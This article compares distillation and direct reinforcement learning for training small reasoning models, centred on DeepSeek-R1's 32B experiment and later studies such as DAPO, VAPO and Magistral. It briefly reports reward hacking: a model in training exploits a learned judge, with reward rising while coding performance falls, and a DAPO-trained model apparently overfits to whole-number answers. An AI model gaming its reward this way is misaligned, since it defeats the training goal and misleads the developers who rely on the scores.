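# Distillation from stronger models versus direct reinforcement learning for small models

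## How a small model learns from a teacher's solutions and from its own attempts

Distillation and reinforcement learning are two ways of training a language model to work through problems in mathematics, programming and science. In distillation, a small model learns from solutions written by a stronger model. In reinforcement learning, the small model writes its own solutions, and a program rewards those that reach the right answer. The choice between them drew attention in January 2025, when the Chinese company DeepSeek released a large reasoning model, R1, and six smaller distilled models. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reported that distillation clearly beat reinforcement learning on one 32-billion-parameter model.

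Both methods start from a base model, which is a language model that has been pretrained but not trained further. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token (a word or a fragment of one) across a very large body of text. R1's base model was pretrained on 14.8 trillion tokens. A base model continues text and does little else. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025), a textbook on the later stages of training, gives an example using the opening "The president of the united states in 2006 was". The base version of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B names George W. Bush, then continues with text about the governor of Florida, an executive order, a gambling law and the calendar for 2009. Tülu 3 405B, which has gone through post-training, gives the name and the dates in office and stops. Post-training covers everything after pretraining that shapes how a model reasons, answers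 and behaves, including both distillation and reinforcement learning.

Both methods try to produce a model that writes a good reasoning trace, the intermediate steps that come before the final answer. The model conditions every later token on the trace, so a useful early step makes a correct answer more probable. Traces can be long, with the mathematical examples in DeepSeek's training set averaging about 6,100 tokens. One example published by DeepSeek works through a minimisation problem, breaks off when the formula comes out very simple, goes back over the derivation in five numbered points, then continues to the answer, 12.

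### Distillation

The stronger model is the teacher and the small one is the student. The developer collects questions with known answers and has the teacher attempt each of them several times. Because the teacher picks its tokens partly at random, the attempts differ and some are wrong, so the developer filters out the wrong ones. DeepSeek kept only attempts with correct answers, and also threw out those that mixed languages or contained long paragraphs or blocks of code. When no simple rule could determine whether an answer was correct, it had another of its models, DeepSeek-V3, judge the attempt against the reference answer.

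DeepSeek kept about 600,000 reasoning examples and added roughly 200,000 others on writing, translation, factual questions and similar tasks. The full set had about 805,000 examples averaging 5,355 tokens each, or about 4.3 billion tokens in total. An intermediate version of R1, which had just been trained with reinforcement learning, wrote the reasoning examples. DeepSeek trained its distilled students to imitate this set without using rewards, so reinforcement learning influenced them only through the teacher's examples.

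The student then goes through supervised fine-tuning on this text. At each position it receives the question and everything the teacher wrote up to that point, and it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. Training raises the probability of the token the teacher actually wrote. In symbols, for a question $x$ and a teacher's solution with tokens $y_1, \dots, y_T$, the student with parameters $\theta$ has the loss

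$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log P_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1}),$$

averaged over the training set. This is the cross-entropy loss, the same one that drives pretraining, and only the text is new. A token to which the student already gave a probability of 0.9 adds about 0.11 to the loss. One to which it gave 0.01 adds 4.6, so most of the pressure falls on the places where the student would have written something else. DeepSeek ran through its set two or three times, 64 examples to an update, for students of between 1.5 and 70 billion parameters. (R1 has 671 billion, so "small" is a relative term.)

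The older, narrower meaning of "distillation", as Lambert explains, is training a student to match the teacher's whole probability distribution over possible next tokens. This distribution carries more information than the single token the teacher chose, but using it requires access to the teacher's internal probabilities. Distillation on traces needs only text, so a developer can do it with a teacher that is available only as a paid online service, if the terms of service allow it.

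### Direct reinforcement learning

Direct reinforcement learning trains a small base model with rewards and uses no teacher traces in post-training. The definition covers only post-training because pretraining data may already contain other models' writing. DeepSeek says it did not deliberately include synthetic text in its base model's pretraining data, but it found that some web pages in the data contained many answers from OpenAI's models.

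Training proceeds in rounds. The student receives a question and writes a group of attempts at it, 16 in DeepSeek's runs, and a checker scores each one. For mathematics, the checker compares the final answer with the reference and returns 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. For programming, it runs the code against test cases. The method works only where a program can check correctness, so DeepSeek left out mathematical proofs, which are hard to check automatically. The checker doesn't assess the reasoning, so a lucky guess at the end of a bad argument scores the same 1 as a sound derivation. For the same reason, filtering a teacher's solutions by their final answers will let some faulty ones into a distillation set.

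A developer could instead train a second neural network to judge the attempts. DeepSeek avoided this for reasoning tasks because a model in training tends to exploit flaws in such a judge, which is known as reward hacking. When DeepSeek used a learned judge for helpfulness, the reward rose while performance on programming contests fell.

The scores still have to become changes in the model. DeepSeek's method for this step is Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO, which the company introduced in its earlier DeepSeekMath work. ("Policy" is the reinforcement-learning term for the model, seen as a set of probabilities over what to write.) GRPO compares each attempt with the others at the same question. If the $G$ attempts in a group earn rewards $r_1, \dots, r_G$, attempt $i$ has the advantage

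$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)},$$

where std is the standard deviation.

Suppose that 4 of 16 attempts are correct. The mean reward is 0.25. The standard deviation, in the version that *Klear-Reasoner* (2025) writes out, with division by the group size, is the square root of 0.1875, or 0.433. Each correct attempt then has an advantage of 0.75 / 0.433, about +1.73, and each wrong one has −0.25 / 0.433, about −0.58. Every token in an attempt carries that attempt's advantage, so in a correct solution the wrong turns that the student later repaired get the same +1.73 as the decisive step. Other counts give other values:

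| Correct attempts out of 16 | Advantage of a correct attempt | Advantage of a wrong attempt |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | none to score | 0 |
| 1 | +3.87 | −0.26 |
| 4 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 8 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 15 | +0.26 | −3.87 |
| 16 | 0 | none to score |

The top row matters most for small models. If all 16 attempts fail, every reward equals the mean, every advantage is zero, and the model learns nothing from the question. The same happens when all 16 succeed, but then the model had little left to learn from it. Weaker students fail all 16 more often. If each attempt independently has a 5% chance of success, all 16 fail 44% of the time; with a 1% chance, they all fail 85% of the time. *Rewarding the Unlikely* (2025), a paper on GRPO, handles this by storing attempts with nonzero advantage and updating the model only once enough have accumulated. Each update then uses a full batch, but the computation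 used for the failed groups is still wasted.

Researchers disagree about whether to divide by the standard deviation. The division gives extra weight to questions that the student nearly always fails or nearly always passes. Lambert calls this a bias and reports a proposal by Liu and colleagues to drop the division. Without it, a lone success among 16 attempts would have an advantage of 0.94 instead of 3.87, while a success in an evenly split group would have 0.5 instead of 1. But a lone success on a hard question is arguably the most informative event in the procedure, and Lambert points out that dropping the division reduces its influence.

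GRPO then adjusts the parameters to make tokens with a positive advantage more probable and tokens with a negative advantage less probable. For each token, it divides the probability under the current model by the probability under the model that wrote the token. This ratio starts at 1, and training maximises the ratio times the advantage, averaged over the group. Without a limit, a few attempts could change the model a lot, so GRPO clips the ratio. The clip takes effect only when a token with a positive advantage has a ratio above 1 + ε, or a token with a negative advantage has one below 1 − ε. The objective then stops changing with the ratio, so the token no longer contributes to the update. Values of ε around 0.2 are common, but DeepSeek used 10 in the first round of reinforcement learning for R1. This lets a token become eleven times as probable before the clip takes effect, and it sets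 the lower limit at −9, which has no effect because a ratio of probabilities can't be negative. DeepSeek found that tighter clipping discarded the signal from many tokens and made the model worse, while looser clipping risked instability.

The full objective also includes a penalty for drifting from a reference copy of the model. DeepSeek gave this penalty a very small weight, 0.001, and replaced the reference with the latest model every 400 updates. Many implementations omit the penalty, according to *On the optimization dynamics of RLVR* (2025), a theoretical study of reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR).

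GRPO is a variant of an older algorithm, Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), that requires less computation. PPO trains a second network, usually about as large as the model itself, to predict from a half-written answer how much reward it will earn, and GRPO does without this network. DeepSeek argues that this prediction is especially hard for long reasoning traces, where the model may later revise or contradict what it wrote first. In DeepSeek's own test on mathematics problems, PPO did considerably worse than GRPO with PPO's usual settings but came close after careful tuning, so the case for GRPO rests more on convenience and lower computing requirements than on better results.

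### Whose text the student learns from

Both methods use the same kind of checker. Distillation uses it to discard the teacher's failed attempts, so the student imitates only the rest. Reinforcement learning uses it to score the student's own attempts, and the failed ones also contribute to training because GRPO makes them less probable.

Training is on-policy when the model learns from text it has just written, and off-policy when the text comes from another source. Distillation on a teacher's traces is off-policy, while direct reinforcement learning is on-policy in principle but only approximately so in practice. DeepSeek generated 8,192 attempts at a time and split them into 16 batches, so the model had already changed 15 times by the time it trained on the last batch. The probability ratio in GRPO corrects for this lag. Whether training is on-policy is also separate from whether it uses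 a teacher or a reward. In on-policy distillation, for example, the student writes the attempt and the teacher's probabilities are used to score every token.

### pass@1 and pass@k

Comparisons between the two methods mostly report pass@1, the chance that a single attempt at a question is correct. Evaluators estimate it from many attempts. On AIME 2024, a set of 30 problems from an American high-school competition, *DeepSeek-R1* averages the correctness of 64 answers per problem. With only one answer per problem, one lucky guess would raise the score by more than three points. DeepSeek trained R1-Zero, a version of the large model, with reinforcement learning and no traces, and its pass@1 on AIME 2024 rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training.

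The companion measure, pass@k, is the chance that at least one of $k$ attempts is correct. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability $p$, then

$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - (1-p)^k.$$

A model with a 5% chance of solving a question on each attempt has a pass@1 of 5% and a pass@64 of about 96% on that question. The formula applies to one question at a time, so it can't be used to calculate a benchmark's average pass@64 from its average pass@1. A model that always solves 5% of the questions and never solves the rest also has an average pass@1 of 5%, but its average pass@64 is still 5%.

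For someone who wants one answer, pass@1 matters most, because a correct solution among 64 is of little use without a way to recognise it. Reinforcement learning uses a checker to recognise correct solutions. With groups of 16 attempts, the student's pass@16 on a question is exactly the chance that a group contains a correct attempt to reinforce. If a base model's pass@k is much higher than its pass@1, it can already produce correct solutions, but only rarely, and a developer may need only to make them more common. When pass@k is also near zero, there are almost no correct attempts to reward, but a teacher's traces can at least show the student a correct solution.

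The practical question about the two methods is which one produces the better small model from a given base model and budget. A second question is where the trained model's properties come from. Its skill at mathematics could have been present in the base model, learned from the teacher's text, or developed through reinforcement learning. Its alignment properties (dispositions such as honesty, refusing harmful requests, and not exploiting flaws in a reward) could have any of the same three origins, and not necessarily the same one as its skill.

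## The DeepSeek-R1 experiment on one 32-billion-parameter base model

DeepSeek tried both methods on Qwen2.5-32B, a base model Alibaba released in 2024. It trained one copy with reinforcement learning alone and fine-tuned another on samples mostly generated by a much larger DeepSeek model. The distilled copy scored higher on all four benchmarks, by between 2.7 and 25.6 percentage points. How well this result generalizes depends on how DeepSeek made the larger model and on what else differed between the two copies.

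### How DeepSeek made the teacher

DeepSeek trained the teacher, DeepSeek-R1, from the 671-billion-parameter base model DeepSeek-V3-Base. It had first trained R1-Zero from the same base, using reinforcement learning and no traces. R1-Zero solved competition problems well, but it followed instructions poorly and tended to mix languages, and DeepSeek wanted a product whose reasoning was easy to read. DeepSeek therefore went back to V3-Base and fine-tuned it on a small set of traces, called a "cold start", before any reinforcement learning.

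To make the cold-start set, DeepSeek collected thousands of questions, had R1-Zero answer each one several times, and kept the readable responses with correct answers. Human annotators rewrote some of these traces in a conversational style, then a language model rewrote more of them in the same style and people checked the output. Fine-tuning V3-Base on this set produced Dev1, and reinforcement learning on reasoning questions turned Dev1 into Dev2. Dev2 generated the reasoning traces later used to train the small students. DeepSeek then went back to V3-Base, fine-tuned it on the full set of about 800,000 samples to get Dev3, and produced R1 by training Dev3 with a final round of reinforcement learning that rewarded helpful and harmless answers as well as correct ones.

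| Model | Starting point | Training | AIME 2024 | LiveCodeBench | AlpacaEval 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero | V3-Base | Reinforcement learning | 77.9 | 50.0 | 24.7 |
| Dev1 | V3-Base | Fine-tuning on cold-start traces | 59.0 | 57.5 | 50.1 |
| Dev2 | Dev1 | Reinforcement learning on reasoning | 74.0 | 63.5 | 55.8 |
| Dev3 | V3-Base | Fine-tuning on about 800,000 samples | 78.1 | 64.6 | 62.1 |
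| R1 | Dev3 | Reinforcement learning on reasoning and general tasks | 79.8 | 65.9 | 87.6 |

LiveCodeBench consists of problems from programming contests. AlpacaEval 2.0 uses a language model to judge answers to open-ended requests. The last round of training raised the AlpacaEval 2.0 score by 25.5 points. Dev1 did much worse than R1-Zero on AIME, which DeepSeek attributes to the small cold-start set.

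Dev3 matters for small models because DeepSeek made it by fine-tuning a base model on the same training set that the students received. Dev3 had no reinforcement learning of its own, but it matched Dev2, scoring 78.1% against 74.0% on AIME 2024, a difference of about one problem in 30, and 95.4% against 95.9% on MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems. At the teacher's own size, then, imitating filtered traces transferred practically all of the ability that these two benchmarks measure.

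### The 804,745 samples

The training set is mostly mathematics and programming, and more so by tokens than by samples.

| Domain | Samples | Average tokens | Share of all tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 395,285 | 6,094 | 56% |
| Programming | 211,129 | 7,436 | 36% |
| Science | 10,124 | 4,929 | 1% |
| Logic | 10,395 | 2,739 | 1% |
| General | 177,812 | 1,420 | 6% |

The four reasoning domains add up to 626,933 samples, about 27,000 more than the round 600,000 in DeepSeek's description. The most likely reason is that the other 200,000 samples included software engineering tasks, such as program repair and web development, some of which DeepSeek counted under programming.

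DeepSeek describes the origin of the set in two ways. It says the reasoning traces came from the checkpoint after the first stage of reinforcement learning when it explains how it built the data. But when it introduces the distilled models, it refers to 800,000 samples "generated with DeepSeek-R1". If "DeepSeek-R1" means the finished model, only the first account can be right, because DeepSeek built the finished model from Dev3, which it had already trained on the set.

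The shorter description also leaves out DeepSeek-V3, the company's ordinary chat model. For the general samples, DeepSeek reused parts of V3's fine-tuning data, and for some tasks it prompted V3 to write out its reasoning before the answer. Some of these samples cover "self-cognition", or questions about the model itself. The students therefore learned from at least two models, one of which had learned its style from traces that people had edited.

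Outsiders can check little of this. According to Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*, DeepSeek clarified what kinds of data it had used after peer reviewers for *Nature* commented. *Why Did I Criticize That AI Paper Featured on the Cover of Nature?*, written by someone who published a commentary on the study, still objects to "opaque training data disclosure" and says the results are difficult to reproduce. DeepSeek writes that it is releasing its fine-tuning and reinforcement learning data publicly, but the preprint has only "xxx" where the address should be.

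### The two 32-billion-parameter models

DeepSeek trained Qwen2.5-32B with reinforcement learning on mathematics, programming and science questions for more than 10,000 steps. In each step, the model made 16 attempts at each of 32 questions, and each attempt could be up to 32,768 tokens long. DeepSeek calls the resulting model Qwen2.5-32B-Zero. To make the distilled model, it fine-tuned the same base model on the 804,745 samples. DeepSeek expected that reinforcement learning after distillation would raise the scores substantially, but left it out to show the effect of distillation alone.

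| Benchmark | Reinforcement learning | Distillation | Difference | Share of errors removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 47.0 | 72.6 | 25.6 | 48% |
| MATH-500 | 91.6 | 94.3 | 2.7 | 32% |
| GPQA Diamond | 55.0 | 62.1 | 7.1 | 16% |
| LiveCodeBench | 40.2 | 57.2 | 17.0 | 28% |

The scores are pass@1 in percent. The last column divides the difference by the percentage of answers that the reinforcement learning model got wrong.

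The distilled model's lead varies widely across benchmarks. On AIME 2024 it solved nearly eight more problems out of 30. On MATH-500 both models scored close to the maximum, which left little room for improvement, but the distilled model still made about a third fewer errors. The proportional reduction in errors was smallest on GPQA Diamond, which has doctoral-level questions in physics, chemistry and biology. The training data may partly explain this, since science made up only about 1% of the distillation set. Such questions also depend on knowledge, which a model acquires mostly in pretraining, and both models had the same pretraining.

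The distilled model still led, by 83.3% to 60.0%, when DeepSeek took the most common answer from 64 attempts at each AIME problem. The reinforcement learning model's score with 64 attempts was also lower than the distilled model's score with one.

The reinforcement learning run was respectable by the standards of the time. Its scores are within three points of those of QwQ-32B-Preview, Alibaba's reasoning model of the same size, which got 50.0% on AIME 2024, 90.6% on MATH-500, 54.5% on GPQA Diamond and 41.9% on LiveCodeBench. DeepSeek doesn't list scores for the Qwen2.5-32B base model alongside these, so the comparison shows the difference between the two methods but not how much either one changed the base model's scores.

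DeepSeek's results also allow a comparison across model sizes. R1-Zero and Qwen2.5-32B-Zero were both trained with reinforcement learning alone, on base models of 671 and 32 billion parameters. The smaller model scored 30.9 points lower on AIME 2024, 4.3 lower on MATH-500, 20.8 lower on GPQA Diamond and 9.8 lower on LiveCodeBench. Dev3 and the distilled 32B model were both fine-tuned on the same samples, and the smaller model scored only 5.5, 1.1, 9.1 and 7.4 points lower. Scores therefore fell more with reinforcement learning than with distillation on every benchmark when the base model was smaller, although only slightly more in programming. This is weak evidence, because the two base models come from different companies and differ in more than size. It is consistent with how GRPO works, since a weaker model produces fewer correct attempts to reinforce.

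### The other students and the small models that failed

DeepSeek distilled the same set into five more models.

| Starting model | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | GPQA Diamond | LiveCodeBench | Codeforces rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 28.9 | 83.9 | 33.8 | 16.9 | 954 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 55.5 | 92.8 | 49.1 | 37.6 | 1189 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 50.4 | 89.1 | 49.0 | 39.6 | 1205 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 69.7 | 93.9 | 59.1 | 53.1 | 1481 |
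| Qwen2.5-32B | 72.6 | 94.3 | 62.1 | 57.2 | 1691 |
| Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct | 70.0 | 94.5 | 65.2 | 57.5 | 1633 |

The distilled 14B model beat the 32B reinforcement learning model on all four shared benchmarks, with fewer than half the parameters. The distilled 7B model scored higher than the 32B model on the two mathematics benchmarks but lower on science and programming. The table doesn't isolate the effect of size, because the distilled models' starting points differed in other ways. The 1.5B and 7B models started from bases with extra mathematical training, and the 70B model started from one that Meta had already post-trained.

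On AIME 2024, the score of the distilled Qwen models rises by 26.6 points from 1.5B to 7B, but by 14.2 from 7B to 14B and 2.9 from 14B to 32B. The 32B student is only 1.4 points behind Dev2, the model that wrote the traces, so the teacher's ability, rather than the student's size, may limit its score.

DeepSeek says its 1.5B model outscored the best closed models in mathematics, referring to GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Those two scored 9.3% and 16.0% on AIME 2024, but they weren't trained to write long reasoning traces. OpenAI's o1, which was, scored 79.2%. The 1.5B model fell well behind GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet on GPQA Diamond and LiveCodeBench. DeepSeek reports only reasoning scores for its students, with none for safety.

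DeepSeek first tried direct reinforcement learning on a 7B model and a 16B mixture-of-experts model, which uses only part of its parameters for each token. Neither improved meaningfully on AIME. As their responses grew longer, the models began to repeat themselves, and the extra length didn't lead to better answers. DeepSeek saw substantial gains only after moving to models of 32, 230 and 671 billion parameters. It concluded that the success of reinforcement learning from a base model depends heavily on the model's capacity, and it advised other researchers to use large models.

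Yet DeepSeek also reports success with direct reinforcement learning on a 7B model, Qwen2-Math-7B. Alibaba released it in August 2024, a month before OpenAI launched o1, and DeepSeek chose it to ensure that the base model hadn't been trained on traces from reasoning models. After about 10,000 updates, it scored 22.3% on AIME 2024 and 18.1% on AIME 2025, compared with 7.9% and 4.6% for Qwen2-Math-7B-Instruct, Alibaba's own post-trained version.

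DeepSeek doesn't explain why this result differs from the earlier failures, and it doesn't name the 7B model that failed. A model with specialised mathematical pretraining would produce more correct attempts for the reward to reinforce, which could explain the difference. DeepSeek may also have improved its training recipe between the two runs. The choice of baseline could also contribute, because DeepSeek compares the 22.3% with the score of a sibling model that had different post-training, and gives no score for Qwen2-Math-7B before reinforcement learning. The gain over the starting point could therefore be larger or smaller than the 14.4 points between the siblings.

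I think the early failures are better evidence that a small model needs a suitable base than that there is a fixed size threshold above 7B. Even the successful run scored far below the distilled models, which reached 28.9% at 1.5B and 55.5% at 7B, although both distilled models started from the newer Qwen2.5 generation.

### What the teacher cost

DeepSeek prices its training at $2 an hour for each H800, a graphics processor (GPU) made by Nvidia.

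| Item | GPU hours | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero | 101,000 | $202,000 |
| Creating the fine-tuning data | 5,000 | $10,000 |
| R1 | 41,000 | $82,000 |
| Total | 147,000 | $294,000 |

These figures exclude the pretraining of V3-Base, the annotators' wages, the failed experiments and both 32B runs. DeepSeek gives no cost for either 32B run, so readers cannot compare the two runs' costs to check its claim that distillation is the economical choice.

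The cost of distillation depends on whether the developer must also train the teacher. DeepSeek released R1 under a permissive licence, so a developer who can download it pays only to generate traces and fine-tune the student. If 5,000 GPU hours is a fair estimate for generating the traces, the data costs about $10,000. A developer with no stronger model to copy must build one. DeepSeek's cold-start traces came from R1-Zero, so producing its distillation set took at least the 106,000 GPU hours for R1-Zero and the data, plus whatever share of R1's 41,000 hours went into Dev1 and Dev2. Divided among six students, the 106,000 hours alone come to almost 18,000 each.

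Most of the teacher's training cost came from reinforcement learning. DeepSeek's experiment therefore compares reinforcement learning on a very large model, which the small model then imitates, with reinforcement learning on the small model itself.

### What differed between the two runs

Comparisons between released reasoning models are often hard to interpret. Hariri, Chen and colleagues (2026) point out in *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* that two such models may differ at once in their training signals, reasoning styles, compute budgets and methods of combining answers. DeepSeek avoided some of these problems by comparing two models with the same base, and it describes a single test procedure for all its models, with the same sampling settings and length limit. It averaged results over 64 attempts per question on AIME and GPQA Diamond, 16 on MATH-500 and 8 on LiveCodeBench.

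The training was much less equal, starting with the questions. DeepSeek's reinforcement learning data contains 26,000 questions in mathematics, 17,000 in programming and 22,000 in science. If the 32B run used this pool, it went through each question about five times. The distillation set had more than 600,000 reasoning samples, including answers to questions that no simple rule could check. DeepSeek doesn't say how many distinct questions these samples covered, but the distilled model probably saw a wider range of problems. To isolate the effect of the method, DeepSeek would have had to give both models the same questions.

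Only the distilled model was trained on the general samples. They make up only 6% of the tokens and have little to do with competition mathematics, so they probably explain little of the gap, but DeepSeek didn't train a distilled model without them to test this.

Reinforcement learning probably involved more text than distillation, however. Ten thousand steps of 512 attempts make 5.12 million attempts. DeepSeek doesn't report their average length, but if they were as long as the distillation samples, they came to about 27 billion tokens, all of which the model had to generate and then learn from. The distilled student went through its 4.3 billion tokens two or three times, for a total of 9 to 13 billion, and generated none. On this rough estimate, training the student took less compute with distillation, as DeepSeek says, if the compute used to train and run the teacher isn't counted.

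Comparing models of equal size also doesn't show whether the developer used the compute well. In *Scale or Reason?*, Boizard, Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues (2025) make this criticism of DeepSeek's work and others'. They had one teacher answer every question twice, once with its reasoning mode on and once with it off, and trained students of 0.5 to 14 billion parameters on one kind of answer or the other. The answers with reasoning were 5 to 20 times longer. At equal size, students trained on them did better in 28 of 40 comparisons. At equal compute, a larger student trained on the short answers usually did as well or better. On general multiple-choice tests, for example, a 7B student trained on short answers matched a 3B student trained on long ones and used a fifth of the training compute.

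Boizard and colleagues found that traces were worth the extra compute on open-ended questions for students of 7B and above. The 32B model's size and the questions in AIME and MATH-500 fit that description, so their results don't count against DeepSeek's choice of traces there. They didn't test reinforcement learning, so their results don't help compare the two methods. Neither DeepSeek's table nor its text gives the length of the two 32B models' answers, which a developer running the model every day would also want to know.

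The reinforcement learning recipe also dates from 2024, when few teams had experience with such training. DeepSeek reports one run of it on Qwen2.5-32B, and later recipes took the same base model above 47.0% on AIME 2024. A better teacher could likewise have raised the distilled model's score.

DeepSeek concludes that distillation gives excellent results, while small models trained with large-scale reinforcement learning "require enormous computational power and may not even achieve the performance of distillation". The experiment supports the performance claim for this base model and this recipe, but it doesn't measure computational power. DeepSeek also concludes that going beyond human intelligence "may still require more powerful base models and larger-scale reinforcement learning". The experiment doesn't test this, since neither 32B model came near that level. The closest evidence it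 offers is that the distilled model scored below Dev2 on all four benchmarks, by 1.4 points on AIME 2024, 1.6 on MATH-500, 8.6 on GPQA Diamond and 6.3 on LiveCodeBench.

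## Later comparisons that confirm or reverse the result

DeepSeek's experiment found a gap of 25.6 points between the two methods on AIME 2024. Within two months, another team had beaten DeepSeek's reinforcement learning score starting from the same base model. By September 2026, at least three more groups had compared the methods. One found distillation clearly ahead, one found a near tie, and one found reinforcement learning ahead on seven of eight base models. These results conflict less than they seem to, because the teachers differed greatly in strength and the tests differed greatly in difficulty.

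### Better reinforcement learning on Qwen2.5-32B

*DAPO* (2025) describes a reinforcement learning recipe from ByteDance and Tsinghua University. The team's first attempt, with plain GRPO on Qwen2.5-32B, reached 30% on AIME 2024, 17 points below DeepSeek's run. The team suspected that DeepSeek's report had left out important details, and looked for problems in its own training.

The attempts in some groups became almost identical early on, which left GRPO little to compare. The usual clip contributes to this. With ε at 0.2, a token with a probability of 0.01 can rise only to 0.012 before it drops out of the update, while a token at 0.9 effectively has no upper limit. The team raised the upper limit to 0.28 and left the lower one at 0.2. It also gave every token in a batch the same weight, whereas GRPO had given less weight to tokens in long attempts. Finally, it softened the penalty on attempts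 that ran into the length limit, since their reasoning may have been sound.

The largest gain, from 42% to 50%, came from dropping groups whose attempts all succeeded or all failed, which gives them zero advantage, and sampling more questions until the batch was full. The team added its changes one at a time, so the gain from each may depend on the order.

The final score of 50% closes 3.0 points, or about 12%, of the 25.6-point gap between DeepSeek's two models. The run used 17,000 mathematics questions with whole-number answers and half as many training steps as DeepSeek's. The step count somewhat understates the computation used, because the model also generated the attempts in the discarded groups.

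A month later, ByteDance's *VAPO* (2025) reported 60.4% from the same base model, again without any fine-tuning data, which closes about 52% of the gap. VAPO restores PPO's reward-predicting network, which GRPO omits. Plain PPO scored only 5% in this setting. ByteDance trained the prediction network before starting on the model itself, adjusted how it calculated advantages according to the length of each answer, and also trained the model to imitate its own correct attempts. The run took 5,000 steps, and repeated runs gave similar results.

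The scores of the plain GRPO run and the ByteDance run with a prediction network differed by 30.4 points because of the recipe alone, which is more than the difference DeepSeek found between distillation and reinforcement learning. Neither run reached the distilled model's 72.6%, although the teams ran AIME with different settings, so gaps of a few points between their reports mean little.

### Distillation from 920 answers

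The strongest support for DeepSeek's result comes from a much smaller distillation set. In *Why Distillation can Outperform Zero-RL*, Hu, Lu and colleagues (2025) collected all 920 AIME problems from 1983 to 2023 and had DeepSeek's R1 answer each one once. R1 got 85.4% right. The team kept the roughly 134 wrong answers and fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B for five passes over the whole set. They then compared the resulting model with three openly released models that other groups had trained from the same base using only reinforcement learning.

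| Benchmark | Distilled | DAPO | Open-Reasoner-Zero | SimpleRL-Zoo | Base model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training questions | 920 | 17,000 | 57,000 | 8,000 | none |
| AIME 2024 | 61.2 | 50.6 | 41.9 | 27.3 | 16.8 |
| AIME 2025 | 50.0 | 32.9 | 33.3 | 10.2 | 8.3 |
| HMMT February 2025 | 34.6 | 13.8 | 20.9 | 5.4 | 1.9 |
| GPQA Diamond | 60.0 | 48.7 | 57.7 | 48.4 | 34.9 |
| MATH-500 | 93.8 | 68.0 | 90.7 | 89.2 | 70.1 |

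HMMT is another high-school competition, and the scores are pass@1 in percent. A second table in the same paper lists the distilled model at 52.9% on AIME 2025. The distilled model beat the best of the three other models on each test by 10.6 to 16.7 points on the competitions, but by only 2.3 on GPQA Diamond and 3.1 on MATH-500. It still led when the team lowered the sampling temperature, which makes a model's choice of tokens less random.

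The DAPO-trained model scored 68.0% on MATH-500, lower than the untrained base model, but this score is a poor measure of its mathematical ability. The model had seen only whole-number answers in training. On one problem it worked out the correct fraction, 3/56, then gave a whole number as its final answer. On a multiple-choice science question it picked option C but answered "3". Hu and colleagues suggest that the model may have overfitted to the reward. This is a real failure for a user, but it inflates the difference between the two methods on this benchmark.

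The base model's scores also depend on the prompt. Qwen2.5-32B scored 16.8% on AIME 2024 when given only the question, but 4.7% or 5.8% when the question was wrapped in one of two standard prompts. Any estimate of how much a method improved this model therefore depends on which starting score it uses.

Distillation needed far less training than reinforcement learning. The student trained on 4,600 traces, counting repeats, with 16 GPUs. DAPO used half as many steps as DeepSeek. If that means about 5,000 updates with 512 attempts each, its model generated and learned from some 2.6 million attempts. Hu and colleagues estimate that reinforcement learning at this size usually needs more than 64 GPUs for more than 48 hours, but this is a general figure, not a measurement of the three rivals. None of these figures include the compute used for R1. The distilled model took more compute to run, however,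 because its answers on AIME 2024 averaged 13,975 tokens, against 7,916 for DAPO and 1,182 for the SimpleRL-Zoo model.

The result also depends on which models were compared. Hu and colleagues cite ByteDance's recipe but compared only openly released models. ByteDance's 60.4% on AIME 2024 was already public and is practically equal to the distilled model's 61.2%. On that benchmark, the evidence supports the narrower claim that training on 920 answers from a strong teacher matches the best reported reinforcement learning on this base model, using a small fraction of the compute to train the student.

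### Mistral's near tie

*Magistral* (2025) compares the two methods on Mistral Small 3, Mistral's own 24-billion-parameter model. Mistral first trained a larger model, Magistral Medium, with reinforcement learning and no reasoning traces. It then made three versions of the small model: one distilled from Magistral Medium, one trained with reinforcement learning alone, and one distilled and then trained with reinforcement learning.

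The table lists the tests in order of the teacher's lead over the version trained with reinforcement learning alone.

| Benchmark | Teacher | Distilled | Reinforcement learning | Both | Teacher's lead over reinforcement learning | Distilled minus reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiveCodeBench v5 | 59.4 | 52.2 | 46.4 | 55.8 | 13.0 | +5.8 |
| AIME 2025 | 64.9 | 55.6 | 51.9 | 62.8 | 13.0 | +3.7 |
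| LiveCodeBench v6 | 50.3 | 44.6 | 42.4 | 47.4 | 7.9 | +2.2 |
| AIME 2024 | 73.6 | 65.4 | 65.8 | 70.7 | 7.8 | −0.4 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 9.0 | 5.3 | 6.1 | 6.4 | 2.9 | −0.8 |
| GPQA | 70.8 | 63.4 | 68.8 | 68.2 | 2.0 | −5.4 |
| MATH-500 | 94.3 | 93.2 | 95.4 | 95.9 | −1.1 | −2.2 |

Distillation scored higher than reinforcement learning on the three tests where the teacher had its largest leads over the small model trained with reinforcement learning, and lower on the other four. On MATH-500, the small model already outscored the teacher after reinforcement learning alone, so it had little to gain from imitating it. Some of this pattern is a product of the calculation, since an unluckily low reinforcement learning score would raise the numbers in both of the last two columns. But the teacher's lead varies by 14 points across the tests, which is more than chance is likely to produce on tests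 of this kind.

Boizard and colleagues summarise Mistral's results as an average of 60.71 for distillation and 58.91 for reinforcement learning. Both figures are correct for the nine rows in Mistral's table, but two of those rows are AIME scores based on the most common of 64 answers, so each year of AIME counts twice. Without those two rows, the averages are 54.2 and 53.8. The same calculation on DeepSeek's four benchmarks gives 71.55 and 58.45.

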